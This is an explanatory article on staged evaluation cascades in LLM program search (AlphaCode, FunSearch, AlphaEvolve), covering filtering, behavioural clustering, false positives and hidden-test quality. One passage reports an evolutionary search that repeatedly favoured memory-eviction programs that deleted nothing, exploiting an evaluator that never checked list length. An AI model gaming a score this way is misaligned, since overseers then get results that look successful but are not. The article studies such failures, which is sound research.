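# Staged evaluation of generated programs in AlphaCode, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

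## Why program search tests its candidates in stages

In program search, a large language model (a neural network that generates text and code) writes many candidate programs for a given job, and ordinary software runs them and selects which to keep. Most candidates are wrong or mediocre. The method works because testing whether a program is good is often far easier than getting the model to write a good one, so the results depend heavily on the tests and their order.

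Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built three well-known systems of this kind. One of them, AlphaCode, competes in programming contests. Its model reads a problem and writes up to millions of whole programs for it in Python or C++ (Li, Choi et al., *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022). An evaluator is the code that runs a candidate program and returns a score or a verdict. AlphaCode's evaluator runs each program on the example tests, the few sample inputs and outputs that come with the problem, and returns pass or fail. AlphaCode then submits a handful of the programs that pass.

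*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, a method for finding new mathematical objects and better heuristics. A language model writes one function, which is inserted into a human-written program. An evaluator runs the completed program on a set of inputs and scores it. FunSearch discards programs that exceed their time or memory limits or produce invalid output, stores the rest, and includes some of the better ones in the model's next prompt.

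AlphaEvolve works on longer code, with a model that edits a file that may run to hundreds of lines (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user supplies an evaluator function that returns one or more numerical scores. The system stores programs and their scores in a database and draws on them for later prompts.

AlphaCode writes its programs first and selects among them afterwards. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work in a loop, so test results also affect what the model writes next. The search score is the number used to guide this loop while it runs.

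### The cost of testing everything

Running the best available test on every candidate often takes too much computation. FunSearch used about a million programs to get its published results, and Novikov and colleagues report that each evaluation could take at most about 20 minutes on one processor. A million evaluations of that length would take about 333,000 processor-hours, or three months on the 150 evaluators that Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran in parallel. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of programs, but evaluating each one can take around 100 compute-hours. At that rate, a thousand candidates would take 100,000 compute-hours.

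Sometimes limited access to the tests restricts how many candidates can be tested, and more computers don't help. Programming contests judge entries on hidden tests and penalize wrong submissions, so Li and colleagues allowed AlphaCode ten submissions per problem. Without a limit, a system could submit every program it wrote and let the judge do the selecting. Researchers also have to limit their use of any held-out set, meaning test cases they keep out of the search and use only to evaluate its result. If they choose programs by their results on the held-out set, it becomes part of the search.

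Developers usually get around both obstacles by first running tests that need less compute or are more readily available. A gate is a single step that passes or rejects a candidate. An evaluation cascade is a series of tests, usually starting with those that need the least compute, in which a candidate reaches the next test only if it did well enough on the earlier ones.

Suppose a model has written 10,000 candidate programs, and the only trusted test takes an hour per program. Two quicker tests run first. The first takes a second per program and passes 5% of the candidates, and the second takes a minute per program and passes 10% of those that remain.

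| Test | Programs that take it | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-second gate | 10,000 | 1 second | 2.8 hours |
| 1-minute gate | 500 | 1 minute | 8.3 hours |
| Last test | 50 | 1 hour | 50 hours |

The whole thing takes about 61 hours. The last test on every candidate would have taken 10,000.

If the three tests take c₁, c₂ and c₃ seconds, and fractions p₁ and p₂ of the programs that reach the first two tests pass them, the average time per candidate is c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃. Here that is 1 + 3 + 18 = 22 seconds. Most of this time still goes to the last test, so making the 1-second test faster would save almost nothing. But if that test passed 10% of candidates instead of 5%, the total time for all candidates would rise to 119 hours.

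The same calculation appears in much earlier work on computer vision. Viola and Jones, in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), had to examine a huge number of small windows in each image, nearly all of which contained no face. They used simple classifiers first to reject most of the windows and saved the complex ones for the rest. In a trial, they compared a single classifier that used 200 image features with a cascade of ten classifiers that used 20 each. The cascade was about as accurate and almost ten times faster. The idea carries over to program search because nearly all candidate programs fail too.

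Real savings in program search tend to be smaller than in the invented case. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to delete. Their cascade checked that a program was valid code, then ran it on a small fraction of a benchmark, then on a larger held-out portion. About 12% of the programs in their longest completed run got through, and they estimated a roughly eightfold saving.

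Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported a smaller saving in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*. They evolved scaffolds, programs that organise a language model's calls and its use of tools, and their staged evaluation used about 55% of the budget that full evaluation would have needed. Part of the reason is that their screening test used a fifth of the full question set, so even rejecting every candidate at that stage could have cut the budget by at most a factor of five.

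### What the gates throw away

A false negative is a good program that the tests reject. If each of the two gates in the invented case wrongly rejects 10% of the good programs that reach it, 81% of the good programs (0.9 × 0.9) reach the last test, and no later test can recover the other 19%. Removing the 1-minute gate would raise the share to 90%, but testing would then take about 503 hours in total.

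A candidate must pass every stage of a cascade, so the stages' pass rates multiply, for good and bad candidates alike. Viola and Jones used this in their face detector. Ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces keep about 90% of them overall (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.9). If each stage also lets through 30% of the windows without a face, only about six in a million of those windows survive all ten, so no single stage has to be strict. Their first classifier, tuned on a validation set, passed every face and half of the other windows. An early stage can be this lenient because a bad candidate that gets through only adds the computation of the next test, and leniency lowers the risk of permanently losing a good one.

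The 81% figure depends on why the gates reject good programs, because the multiplication uses each gate's error rate on the candidates that reach it. If both gates tend to reject the same kind of good program, such as correct ones that run slowly, the 1-second gate will already have removed most of them, and the 1-minute gate will reject few more.

How much a loss of 19% matters depends on how many good programs there were. If there were twenty, about sixteen get through, and one may be enough. If there was only one, there is nearly a one-in-five chance of losing it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false negatives are the lesser problem, since a system can keep generating programs until the tests accept a correct one. They allow that a test might reject *every* correct program, though they are unsure whether this happens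 in practice. Their argument is strongest where good programs are common. On one of FunSearch's harder problems, only four of 140 runs found the best solution, so wrongly rejecting it in one of those runs would have wasted a great deal of work. When a search builds new programs from earlier ones, a wrong rejection can also lose the better programs that would have followed.

The measured loss in final score is small so far. Luo and colleagues tried their cascade in two search systems and on four benchmarks. The average final score fell from 0.697 to 0.695 in one system and from 0.709 to 0.701 in the other. Nearly all of the fall came from one benchmark, and on two others the cascade did slightly better than full evaluation in both systems. With three runs per setting, these results are weak evidence of any general penalty.

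False negatives can also come from mistakes in the test code. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of a test suite for coding agents that found 28 defects, of which 24 made tests reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. The auditors had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

### Why hard searching finds the holes in a test

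A false positive is a wrong program that passes the tests. Suppose a contest problem asks a yes-or-no question and the answer to all of its example tests is YES. A program that ignores its input and always prints YES will pass. A person trying to solve the problem would be unlikely to write it, but a model that generates 10,000 programs may well write it many times. To guard against this when measuring AlphaCode's performance, Li and colleagues dropped problems whose tests all had the same correct output.

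Suppose 10 of the 10,000 programs are right, and the tests accept 90% of right programs and 1% of wrong ones. The tests then accept 9 right programs and about 100 wrong ones, so a program that passes has roughly an 8% chance of being right. If the model writes 100,000 programs instead, about 90 right programs and 1,000 wrong ones pass, and the chance stays the same. Only a better model or a better test would raise it.

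Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit. They had models of different strengths attempt short programming exercises many times, kept the programs that passed the original tests, and ran them on much more thorough tests. Weaker models produced false positives at a higher rate. Some of them could not match a single attempt by the stronger model GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts filtered through the original tests. When the researchers also penalized each wrong program returned, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

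Those experiments sampled programs independently, so there was no reason to expect the share of false positives among the passing programs to grow as sampling continued. In a search loop, that share can grow because once a program with a wrongly high score enters the database, the system treats it as a success and prompts the model to write similar programs.

Poudel and colleagues observed this in programs that were supposed to discard 88% of the stored memory while keeping the language model's answers accurate. Two runs each produced a program that scored 95.6, close to the 95.7 of a model with its memory intact, because both programs kept everything. An edit had removed the few characters of code that shortened the list of what to keep, and the evaluator never checked the list's length. With that code restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. In a later, longer run, the search found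 a program that discarded the required memory and scored 90.7, but fewer than 200 steps later replaced it with one that deleted nothing and had a higher search score.

### Three jobs for a stage

A stage in a cascade can save computation, choose among the survivors, or certify a result. These jobs call for different kinds of test.

To save computation, an early test should use little compute and seldom reject a good program. It can accept many bad ones, as long as a better test follows.

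Chance becomes a serious problem when choosing among the survivors, because they are all fairly good. If fifty equally good programs are given a noisy test, the top score mostly reflects luck. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found this effect in evolved scaffolds for mathematics questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% between the questions that guided the search and a fresh set. The fresh set was probably harder, but a simple hand-written scaffold that took a majority vote lost only about 5%. When the researchers reran the evolved scaffolds ten times on the original questions, scores fell there too, so luck had inflated the first results. They recommend a two-level cascade that gives the longer test to only the top fifth of candidates, and they estimate that this uses half the resources of giving it to every candidate.

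Comparing programs on the same questions also helps. Good programs from one search tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so using a shared set removes much of the noise from the difference between their scores. Luo and colleagues built a method on this idea, with sparse testing during the search and a further round of comparison at the end. When they removed the final round to measure its effect, the average score fell from 0.708 to 0.691, even though the programs being compared were the same.

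A final, stricter check certifies the result. It can be slow because it runs on only the few candidates chosen at the end. It mainly needs to accept as few wrong programs as possible and to be a test the search has not already adapted to.

Sometimes the search score can do this job as well. When FunSearch looks for a large set of points with no three in a line, the fixed part of the program rejects any point that would break the rule, so a score of 512 means that a valid set of 512 points exists. When it searched for heuristics for packing items into bins, however, a good score meant only that a heuristic suited the problems it was scored on. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved those heuristics on one collection of packing problems and then tested them on separate ones, some with many more items.

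## AlphaCode, 2022: from a million programs to ten submissions

DeepMind, as Google DeepMind was then called, released AlphaCode in February 2022 and published a paper on it in *Science* that December. A human contestant usually writes one program for a problem and repairs it until it works. AlphaCode instead generates many programs and selects among them without repairing any. It discards those that fail the problem's example tests, groups the rest by how they behave, and uses the groups to choose its ten submissions. DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) describes this automatic selection as a replacement for the contestant's own debugging and testing.

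### Making the programs differ

Li and colleagues varied the sampling so that the million programs would not be near-copies of one another. Half are in Python and half in C++. Each prompt also includes a difficulty rating and topic tags, such as "data structures" or "divide and conquer". AlphaCode picks these at random because the contest site Codeforces publishes the real ones only after a contest.

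An experiment with a model of 1 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training) suggests that the variety helps. The model wrote 1,024 programs per problem. It solved 13.5% of the problems when each program had its own random tags, and 11.9% when all the programs for a problem shared one random set. With the true tags, which no contestant would have, it solved 13.3%.

### The example-test filter

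A program passes the filter only if it gets every example test right. Most problems have only one or two of these tests, though a single test can contain several cases.

The Codeforces problem Backspace, for example, gives two strings of letters, s and t. Someone types s letter by letter but may press backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the last letter still there. The program must print YES if this can produce t and NO otherwise. The example test has four pairs of strings, with the answers YES, NO, NO and YES. A program that always prints YES fails. So does a program that only checks whether the letters of t appear in s in the right order, since it prints YES for "ababa" and "bb". A program that checks whether s ends with t gets all four right but is still wrong. It prints NO for "abcd" and "ad", but typing a and b, pressing backspace in place of c and then typing d leaves "ad".

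Li and colleagues measured the filter on the validation set of CodeContests, the dataset of contest problems they released with the system. The set has 117 problems, which they used for development. They drew a million programs per problem from each of five models, and on average less than 1% passed the example tests. For the largest model, with 41 billion parameters, an average of 0.73% passed, or 7,300 programs per problem. At least one of its programs passed on 92.31% of the problems, and AlphaCode had nothing to submit on the other nine. The smallest model, with 300 million parameters, had no passing programs on 21 problems.

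The share of programs that passed varied widely around these averages. It was clearly above zero on just over a third of the problems and close to zero on the rest. The filter might leave tens of thousands of programs for one problem and a handful for another.

The evaluator also rejects some correct programs. About a quarter of the validation problems have more than one right answer, such as any arrangement that meets certain conditions. For each test, the evaluator accepts only the answer that most human solutions printed, so a correct program that prints a different one fails. Li and colleagues considered accepting any answer that a human solution had printed, but found that this let through many more wrong programs.

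### Grouping the survivors by behaviour

Once a program has passed the example tests, AlphaCode has no more known answers to check it against. It can still generate new inputs and compare the outputs of different programs. If a problem has only one right answer and two programs print different ones, at least one of the programs is wrong.

Li and colleagues trained a separate model to write the new test inputs from problem descriptions. It has the same architecture as the models that write programs and began from the same training on public code. For a new problem, AlphaCode runs up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on 50 of these inputs. Programs that print the same outputs on all 50 form a behavioural cluster. Using more inputs or more programs did not improve the results.

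Because the filter comes first, 7,300 survivors need 365,000 runs, instead of 50 million for all the programs.

AlphaCode then submits one program from the largest cluster, one from the next largest, and so on until it has used its ten submissions. If there are only four clusters, it submits one program from each and starts again at the largest, skipping programs it has already submitted. The fifth submission can pass even if the first, from the same cluster, failed, because programs that agree on 50 inputs may differ on the hidden tests, or one may run too slowly.

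Clustering was meant to stop AlphaCode from wasting submissions on programs that differ in their text but do the same thing. Li and colleagues found that starting with the largest cluster worked best. They guess that this is because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to behave the same and so collect in one large cluster. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), on the system's successor, gives only avoiding duplicates as the purpose of clustering. AlphaCode 2 still keeps the ten largest clusters, though, and uses a scoring model to choose a program from each.

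The invented inputs sometimes break the rules of the problem. An invalid input has no right answer, so it can't serve as an ordinary test, but it can still separate programs that use different methods. For example, the Backspace problem allows only lowercase letters. Given "ABCD" and "AD", a correct program will normally still print YES, while the program that checks the end of the string will print NO.

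Other invalid inputs do harm by splitting up correct programs that should be clustered together. Suppose the first line of a Backspace input gives the number of string pairs as four, but only three follow. A Python program will usually stop with an error when it tries to read the missing line, while a C++ program may continue with whatever values its variables hold. The correct programs then fall into two smaller clusters, one for each language.

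Poor inputs can also put correct and incorrect programs in the same cluster. If the generator writes long random strings, the answer to nearly every pair will be NO, and the correct program will give the same outputs as the one that only checks the end of the string. AlphaCode may then pick an incorrect program from the cluster.

Later methods have looser rules for matching programs. *CoSPlay* (2026) describes one that treats a crash as missing evidence rather than a different output, so a program that crashes often may seem to agree with all the others. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, score each program by how many of its outputs match those of the others, so correct programs that disagree on one unusual input can still raise each other's scores.

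### Counting solved problems

Li and colleagues compare selection methods using n@k, the percentage of problems solved when the model generates k programs for each problem and the system submits only n of them. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the n programs passes all the hidden tests. The system has to choose these n programs using only information that a contestant would have. AlphaCode's main setting is 10@k. For example, 10@1,000 means ten submissions chosen from 1,000 programs.

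The related measure pass@k is the percentage of problems solved when the system may submit all k programs. It equals k@k, and no selection method can do better with the same programs. If pass@k were 50% and 10@k were 30%, the model would have written a correct program for half of the problems, but for 20% of all problems the system would have had a correct program and not submitted it.

Both measures depend on which programs the model happens to write. To reduce this noise, researchers draw a large pool of programs and work out the average result for smaller batches taken from it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, gives the usual way to do this for pass@k. If c of the N programs in the pool are correct, the chance that a batch of k contains at least one of them is

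1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/N)^k, gives results that are consistently too low. With one correct program in a pool of ten, a batch of five has a 50% chance of including it, but the simpler formula gives 41%.

For 10@k with filtering alone, Li and colleagues applied similar arithmetic to the programs that pass the example tests, assuming that the system submits ten of them at random. This is quick because it needs only the number of programs that pass the example tests and the number that pass all the tests. The shortcut doesn't work with clustering, so the researchers had to group the programs again for every batch and used only five batches per model at each size.

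### A problem with 300 correct programs

Suppose AlphaCode writes a million programs for a problem, and 7,300 pass the example tests, of which 300 are correct. Ten programs drawn at random from the full million would include a correct one about 0.3% of the time, compared with about 34% for ten drawn from the 7,300 that passed (1 − (7,000/7,300)¹⁰).

Writing more programs would barely change the 34%, since the share of correct ones among the survivors would stay the same.

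Clustering can do better because it uses the number of programs that agree. If the 300 correct programs form one cluster, and the 7,000 wrong ones form clusters of 900, 700, 500 and 400, with the rest in clusters smaller than 300, the correct cluster is the fifth largest. AlphaCode then solves the problem on its fifth submission.

Now suppose that 5,000 of the wrong programs misread the problem in the same way but handle special cases differently, so that they form twelve clusters of just over 400 each. The correct cluster is then at best the thirteenth largest, so all ten submissions fail. Picking ten programs at random would have had a 34% chance of including a correct one.

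*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves a related result for majority voting, in which a system returns only its most common answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, the chance that voting picks the right answer falls to zero as the number of samples grows. AlphaCode submits programs from ten clusters, so by the same reasoning, with enough programs and reliable clusters, it should fail only when at least ten wrong behaviours are more common among the surviving programs than the correct one.

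So a single common mistake can defeat it only if that mistake comes in many versions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar case, in which 34 partly correct programs for one problem failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from the same underlying mistake.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, explicitly assumed that wrong programs are often diverse and rarely agree by chance. But wrong programs also agree for reasons other than chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), programs that different agents had written separately, in different languages, failed on the same cases because they shared a small number of faults, including wrong geometric formulas. Launer and colleagues also found substantial agreement among wrong programs, and they say it limited a training method that rewarded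 a model for matching the most common outputs.

How often this ruins the ranking seems to depend on the problems and on what happens before clustering. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics of 299.87 out of 600 when starting with the largest clusters and 300.10 when picking programs at random. The team had not filtered programs on example tests before clustering, so the clusters may have included many wrong programs that AlphaCode would have rejected.

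### What the filter added

Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing programs from their 1-billion-parameter model: ten at random, ten at random from those that passed the filter, ten by filtering and clustering, and all of them. The solve rate for ten unfiltered programs stayed flat however many the model wrote, as expected, since ten random programs from a million are no better than ten from a thousand. With the filter, the solve rate rose steadily as the model wrote more.

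Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, objected that this makes the system completely dependent on the example tests. He argued that human programmers could usually manage without them, but that AlphaCode's success rate would drop by a factor of about 100.

Other measurements suggest that his figure is about right for the hardest problems if the system has only one submission. Li and colleagues list results for Codex on APPS, an earlier benchmark of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. In one setting, Codex submitted a single program without filtering. In another, it wrote 1,000 programs and submitted one that had passed the example tests.

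| APPS level | One program, no filter | One program, filtered from 1,000 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 5.5 times |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 19 times |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | 152 times |

The effect is much smaller with ten submissions. Chen and colleagues had a later Codex model write 1,000 programs for each of the 165 problems in the CodeContests test set. Ten random submissions solved 4.1% of the problems, and ten submissions that passed an example test solved 14.5%. Submitting all 1,000 would have solved 15.2%, so filtering alone gave nearly all of the possible improvement.

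Davis's broader point, that the filter needs someone to supply correct examples, still holds. Programming contests routinely provide them, but most other programming tasks don't.

### What clustering added

The benefit of clustering depended on how many programs the 1-billion-parameter model generated. The table gives the 10@k results on the validation set. The average number of survivors is based on the 0.59% of this model's programs that passed the example tests.

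| Programs per problem | Average survivors | Filter only | Filter and clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 59 | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| 100,000 | 590 | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,900 | 24.2% | 28.4% |

When AlphaCode generates only 1,000 programs, it usually doesn't have to choose which ones to submit, because ten or fewer remain after filtering. If six remain, it submits all six, and their order doesn't affect whether it solves the problem.

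Sampling 10,000 programs leaves enough survivors to choose from, but cluster size is not yet a good guide to which are correct. In the invented problem, about 73 programs would survive, three of them correct. A wrong behaviour shared by 250 programs in a million would be shared by two or three here, and there could be many such behaviours, so luck would largely determine which of these small clusters got into the top ten. With a million programs, the correct cluster of 300 would reliably be larger than a wrong cluster of 250.

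Li and colleagues also note that clustering works best when enough programs have passed the example tests, so in the Codeforces trial AlphaCode submitted programs in batches instead of continuously.

The 95% confidence intervals with and without clustering overlap at 1,000 and 10,000 programs, but not at 100,000 or a million. These intervals account for variation between trained models and between batches of programs, but not for the choice of problems. With 117 problems, the gain of 4.2 percentage points at a million programs amounts to about five more solved.

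That is still a large effect for AlphaCode, since five changes to the model's training and prompting had together added 4.6 points at the same number of programs. With clustering, 100,000 programs did about as well (24.1%) as a million did without it (24.2%).

Clustering also reduced the number of programs the 41-billion-parameter model needed to solve 31.8% of the validation problems, from a million with the filter alone to 100,000.

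| 41-billion-parameter model | 10@1,000 | 10@10,000 | 10@100,000 | 10@1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, filter only | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| Validation, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| Test, filter only | 15.6% | 23.2% | 27.7% | not reported |
| Test, with clustering | 16.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% | not reported |

With 1,000 programs and about seven survivors on average, clustering raised the validation result by 4.1 points, which doesn't fit the explanation above. Some of this gain could be real, because easier problems leave more than ten survivors even at this size. But the researchers were able to train only one model this large, and they had used validation results to choose the number of inputs and the number of programs to cluster. On the test set, which they had not used for these choices, the gain at 1,000 programs was 0.8 points, little more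 than one problem out of 165. When they pooled programs from this model and one with 9 billion parameters, clustering slightly lowered the test result at 1,000 programs, from 15.8% to 15.6%.

The test-set gains of 2.2 points at 10,000 programs and 1.9 points at 100,000 are probably the fairest estimate of how much clustering helped the largest model. The gains on the validation set are larger.

Chen and colleagues also tested their own version of AlphaCode's clustering on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used five models, with 100 programs per exercise and no example tests. With ten submissions, clustering beat random selection for every model on both sets. The strongest model solved 84.4% of the HumanEval exercises with clustering, up from 74.9% with random selection. With a single submission, clustering improved results in eight of the ten comparisons and slightly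 worsened them in two, both with the same model.

A hundred programs were enough here because no filter had removed any of them and correct programs are common on easy exercises. How many programs are left to choose from, and how many of those are correct, seem to matter more than how many the model writes.

### Three critical components and a remaining gap

Li and colleagues called three components of AlphaCode critical: a large, clean dataset of contest problems for training and evaluation; large models that can write programs quickly; and sampling a very large number of programs, then filtering them by what they do.

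In AlphaCode's experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model trained only on GitHub code solved none of the validation problems with 13,000 programs generated per problem. A plain model of the same size, further trained on contest problems, solved 10.4% of them with ten submissions chosen from 10,000 programs per problem.

Speed mattered because AlphaCode generated so many programs. Its models use a form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text) that needs less memory than the standard one. The 1-billion-parameter version wrote 4.74 programs per second on one of Google's AI chips, compared with 0.37 using standard attention, and solved about the same share of problems either way. At those speeds, a million programs take about 59 hours on a single chip instead of about a month.

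Sampling more programs and selecting among them are each of little use without the other. Without a filter, generating more programs did not improve the solve rate. With filtering and clustering, going from 1,000 programs to a million raised the 1-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 12.2% to 28.4%. Each tenfold increase in the number of programs added between four and six percentage points, so each further gain of that size would require about ten times as many programs.

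Even at the largest scale, 10@k remained far below pass@k. For many problems, the model seemed to have written correct programs, but AlphaCode submitted none of them. Better selection could in principle have solved those problems without a better model.

That gap may overstate how much was lost in selection, because pass@k also counts problems where the only programs that passed the hidden tests were incorrect. The size of any overstatement depends on how good those tests were.

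## AlphaCode, 2022: what the hidden tests caught and missed

Codeforces doesn't publish its hidden tests in full, so Li and colleagues built a substitute for the CodeContests dataset from the tests they could see. They checked by hand how often the substitute accepted incorrect programs, repaired it, and later submitted AlphaCode's programs to the real Codeforces judge.

### Why programs pass the examples and then fail

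Some programs fail on cases that the examples don't cover. One of the hidden tests for Backspace catches a program that only checks whether the string s ends with the string t. In the fifth of the test's ten pairs, s is "wlclsnht" and t is "ct". The correct answer is YES, because well-placed backspaces can reduce s to "ct", but the program prints NO. Over a hundred harder tests follow this one.

Other programs give the right answers too slowly. Backspace allows strings of up to 100,000 letters and has a two-second time limit. A program that compares every letter of s with every letter of t makes 30 comparisons for the longest example pair, but 10 billion for two strings of the maximum length.

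When a problem has several valid answers, a correct program can fail. The Codeforces problem Regular Bracket Sequences requires n different balanced sequences, each made of n pairs of brackets. For n = 3 there are five such sequences, and a program may print any three of them in any order, which makes 60 valid outputs. For problems like this, Codeforces uses a checker, a small program that tests whether the output meets the conditions. CodeContests has no checkers, and its evaluator would accept only one of the 60.

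### Fifty accepted programs, checked by hand

After a contest, Codeforces shows its hidden tests but cuts off any longer than about 400 characters, so the researchers could collect only the short ones and had about 12 tests per problem. The missing long inputs are often the ones that expose slow programs.

To find out how much this mattered, the AlphaCode team had their 1-billion-parameter model attempt problems from CodeContests and two older datasets, APPS and HumanEval. From each dataset, they randomly picked 50 problems the model had apparently solved and examined one accepted program per problem. They repeated this for CodeContests after repairing its tests.

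| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs written per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests before repair | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests after repair | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

Before the repair, only six of the 50 accepted CodeContests programs were both correct and fast enough. Afterwards, 27 were.

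The 4% is two wrong programs out of only 50, so the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 1% to 14%. The interval for the original 62% runs from about 48% to 74%, so the drop to 4% is still a clear improvement.

The comparison with APPS and HumanEval probably understates how good the repaired tests are. The model wrote far more programs per problem for CodeContests, so it was more likely that at least one wrong program would pass the tests for a problem the model couldn't solve. The CodeContests problems were also harder.

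The new tests did much less to filter out slow programs. In the second sample, 21 of the 50 programs were correct but too slow, compared with 13 in the first. The tests seem to have removed most of the wrong programs but left the slow ones, which then made up a larger share of those that passed.

### New tests by mutation

Li and colleagues made the additional tests by mutation, making small random changes to existing test inputs. They raised or lowered integers, swapped or changed letters, and flipped bits in binary inputs. They then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 printed the same output, which became the expected answer. They stopped at 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. They fell short of 200 tests on 6.3% of the problems because the input formats were complicated.

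Changing a single letter in a test input can catch a wrong program. In Backspace, the first example pair is "ababa" and "ba". Changing the fourth letter of the first string gives "abaca", which no longer ends with "ba". The answer is still YES, because someone can press backspace in place of the first a, type b and a, press backspace in place of c, and type the last a. The program that only checks the end of the string prints NO and fails.

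The researchers also removed problems from the validation and test sets if they had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or if all their tests had the same answer.

Mutation is poorly suited to catching slow programs, because changing a letter or a number in a short input usually leaves it short. With ten submissions chosen from 100,000 programs, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 31.6% of the eight hardest validation problems but only 7.8% of 15 considerably easier ones. Li and colleagues attribute the high rates on hard problems to slow programs that the tests accepted and to the small number of problems in each group. The model solved none of the 12 test-set problems in the hardest group.

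*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam et al., 2022) tested published AlphaCode programs on inputs of the largest size each problem allows, using one C++ program and one Python program for each of 22 problems that AlphaCode had solved. Five of the Python programs ran past a five-second limit, as did eight or nine of the C++ programs (the text and the results table differ). For nearly all the slow C++ programs, the most similar human program finished in under a tenth of a second. The researchers generated the inputs themselves and used the same limit for every problem, so these counts don't show exactly how many programs Codeforces would have rejected.

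### Ten contests on the real judge

The Codeforces judge has the full-length tests, enforces each problem's time and memory limits, and can accept different valid answers. Li and colleagues used it to test AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. The contests were over, so the researchers simulated when AlphaCode would have submitted each program running on 7,500 of Google's AI chips. They calculated its score, including penalties, and compared it with the official scoreboard.

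With at most ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field. It averaged 2.4 submissions per problem solved. The researchers estimated its Codeforces rating at 1238, higher than 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. They suggest that its rating looks better than its contest ranks because stronger competitors enter contests more often.

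The 54.3% is an average of three runs, which gave 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%. All three used the same generated programs. The second and third runs put them in a different order and used new inputs for clustering, so the scores differ only because of selection. AlphaCode failed to solve one of the easiest problems in the first run, which stopped at ten submissions. It solved that problem after 345 wrong submissions in the second run and after seven in the third.

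Without the limit of ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode's average rank improved to the top 48.8%, with an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem solved. This result covers only the second and third runs, which averaged about 51.4% with the limit. Removing the limit therefore improved the rank by about 2.5 percentage points, less than the 5.5-point difference between the two headline figures.

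Across the second and third runs, AlphaCode solved 35 problems within the ten-submission limit, counting problems solved in both runs twice. Removing the limit added seven more, after an average of about 160 wrong submissions each. In those seven cases, AlphaCode had written a program that the real judge accepted but had not chosen it among its first ten. At least part of the gap between 10@k and pass@k is therefore a real failure to select correct programs.

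In the trial, the programs that earned AlphaCode its rank passed the same tests as the human entries, so weaknesses in the CodeContests tests could not have inflated that rank. However, the rank depends on the simulated submission times. AlphaCode would have placed in the top 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalties and the top 77.2% with the largest.

AlphaCode also had one advantage over human contestants. When a problem has several valid answers, the organisers may print an unusual one for an example test, and AlphaCode's filter would reject correct programs that print a different one. The researchers avoided this by replacing the printed answer with the one that human solutions gave most often, which contestants could not have known during the contest. Li and colleagues call the advantage slight, but the change affected about five of the 23 different problems that AlphaCode solved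 across all three runs, including those it solved only without the submission limit. It might still have solved some of the five with the original answers.

Real contest sites also accept some wrong programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used AI coding agents to write difficult tests for 106 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, then ran the tests on 20,375 human-written programs that the site had accepted. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs, or 2.9%, and five agents together exposed at least 906, or 4.4%. To confirm each error, the researchers compared the program's output with the outputs of other accepted programs and checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules. They did not count slow programs as wrong.

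*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes two such errors in programs that had earned full marks from the USA Computing Olympiad. One solved the main problem efficiently but then ran an unnecessary loop, which repeated 40 billion times when all 200,000 items in the input were the same. The other marked a missing value with a number that could also occur as a real value.

### Correct programs that the dataset rejects

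The hand check of 50 programs covered only accepted ones, so it could not reveal how many correct programs the tests rejected. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports a later check of the 122 problems in the CodeContests test set that come with Python solutions. For 35 of them, the tests rejected at least one solution labelled correct.

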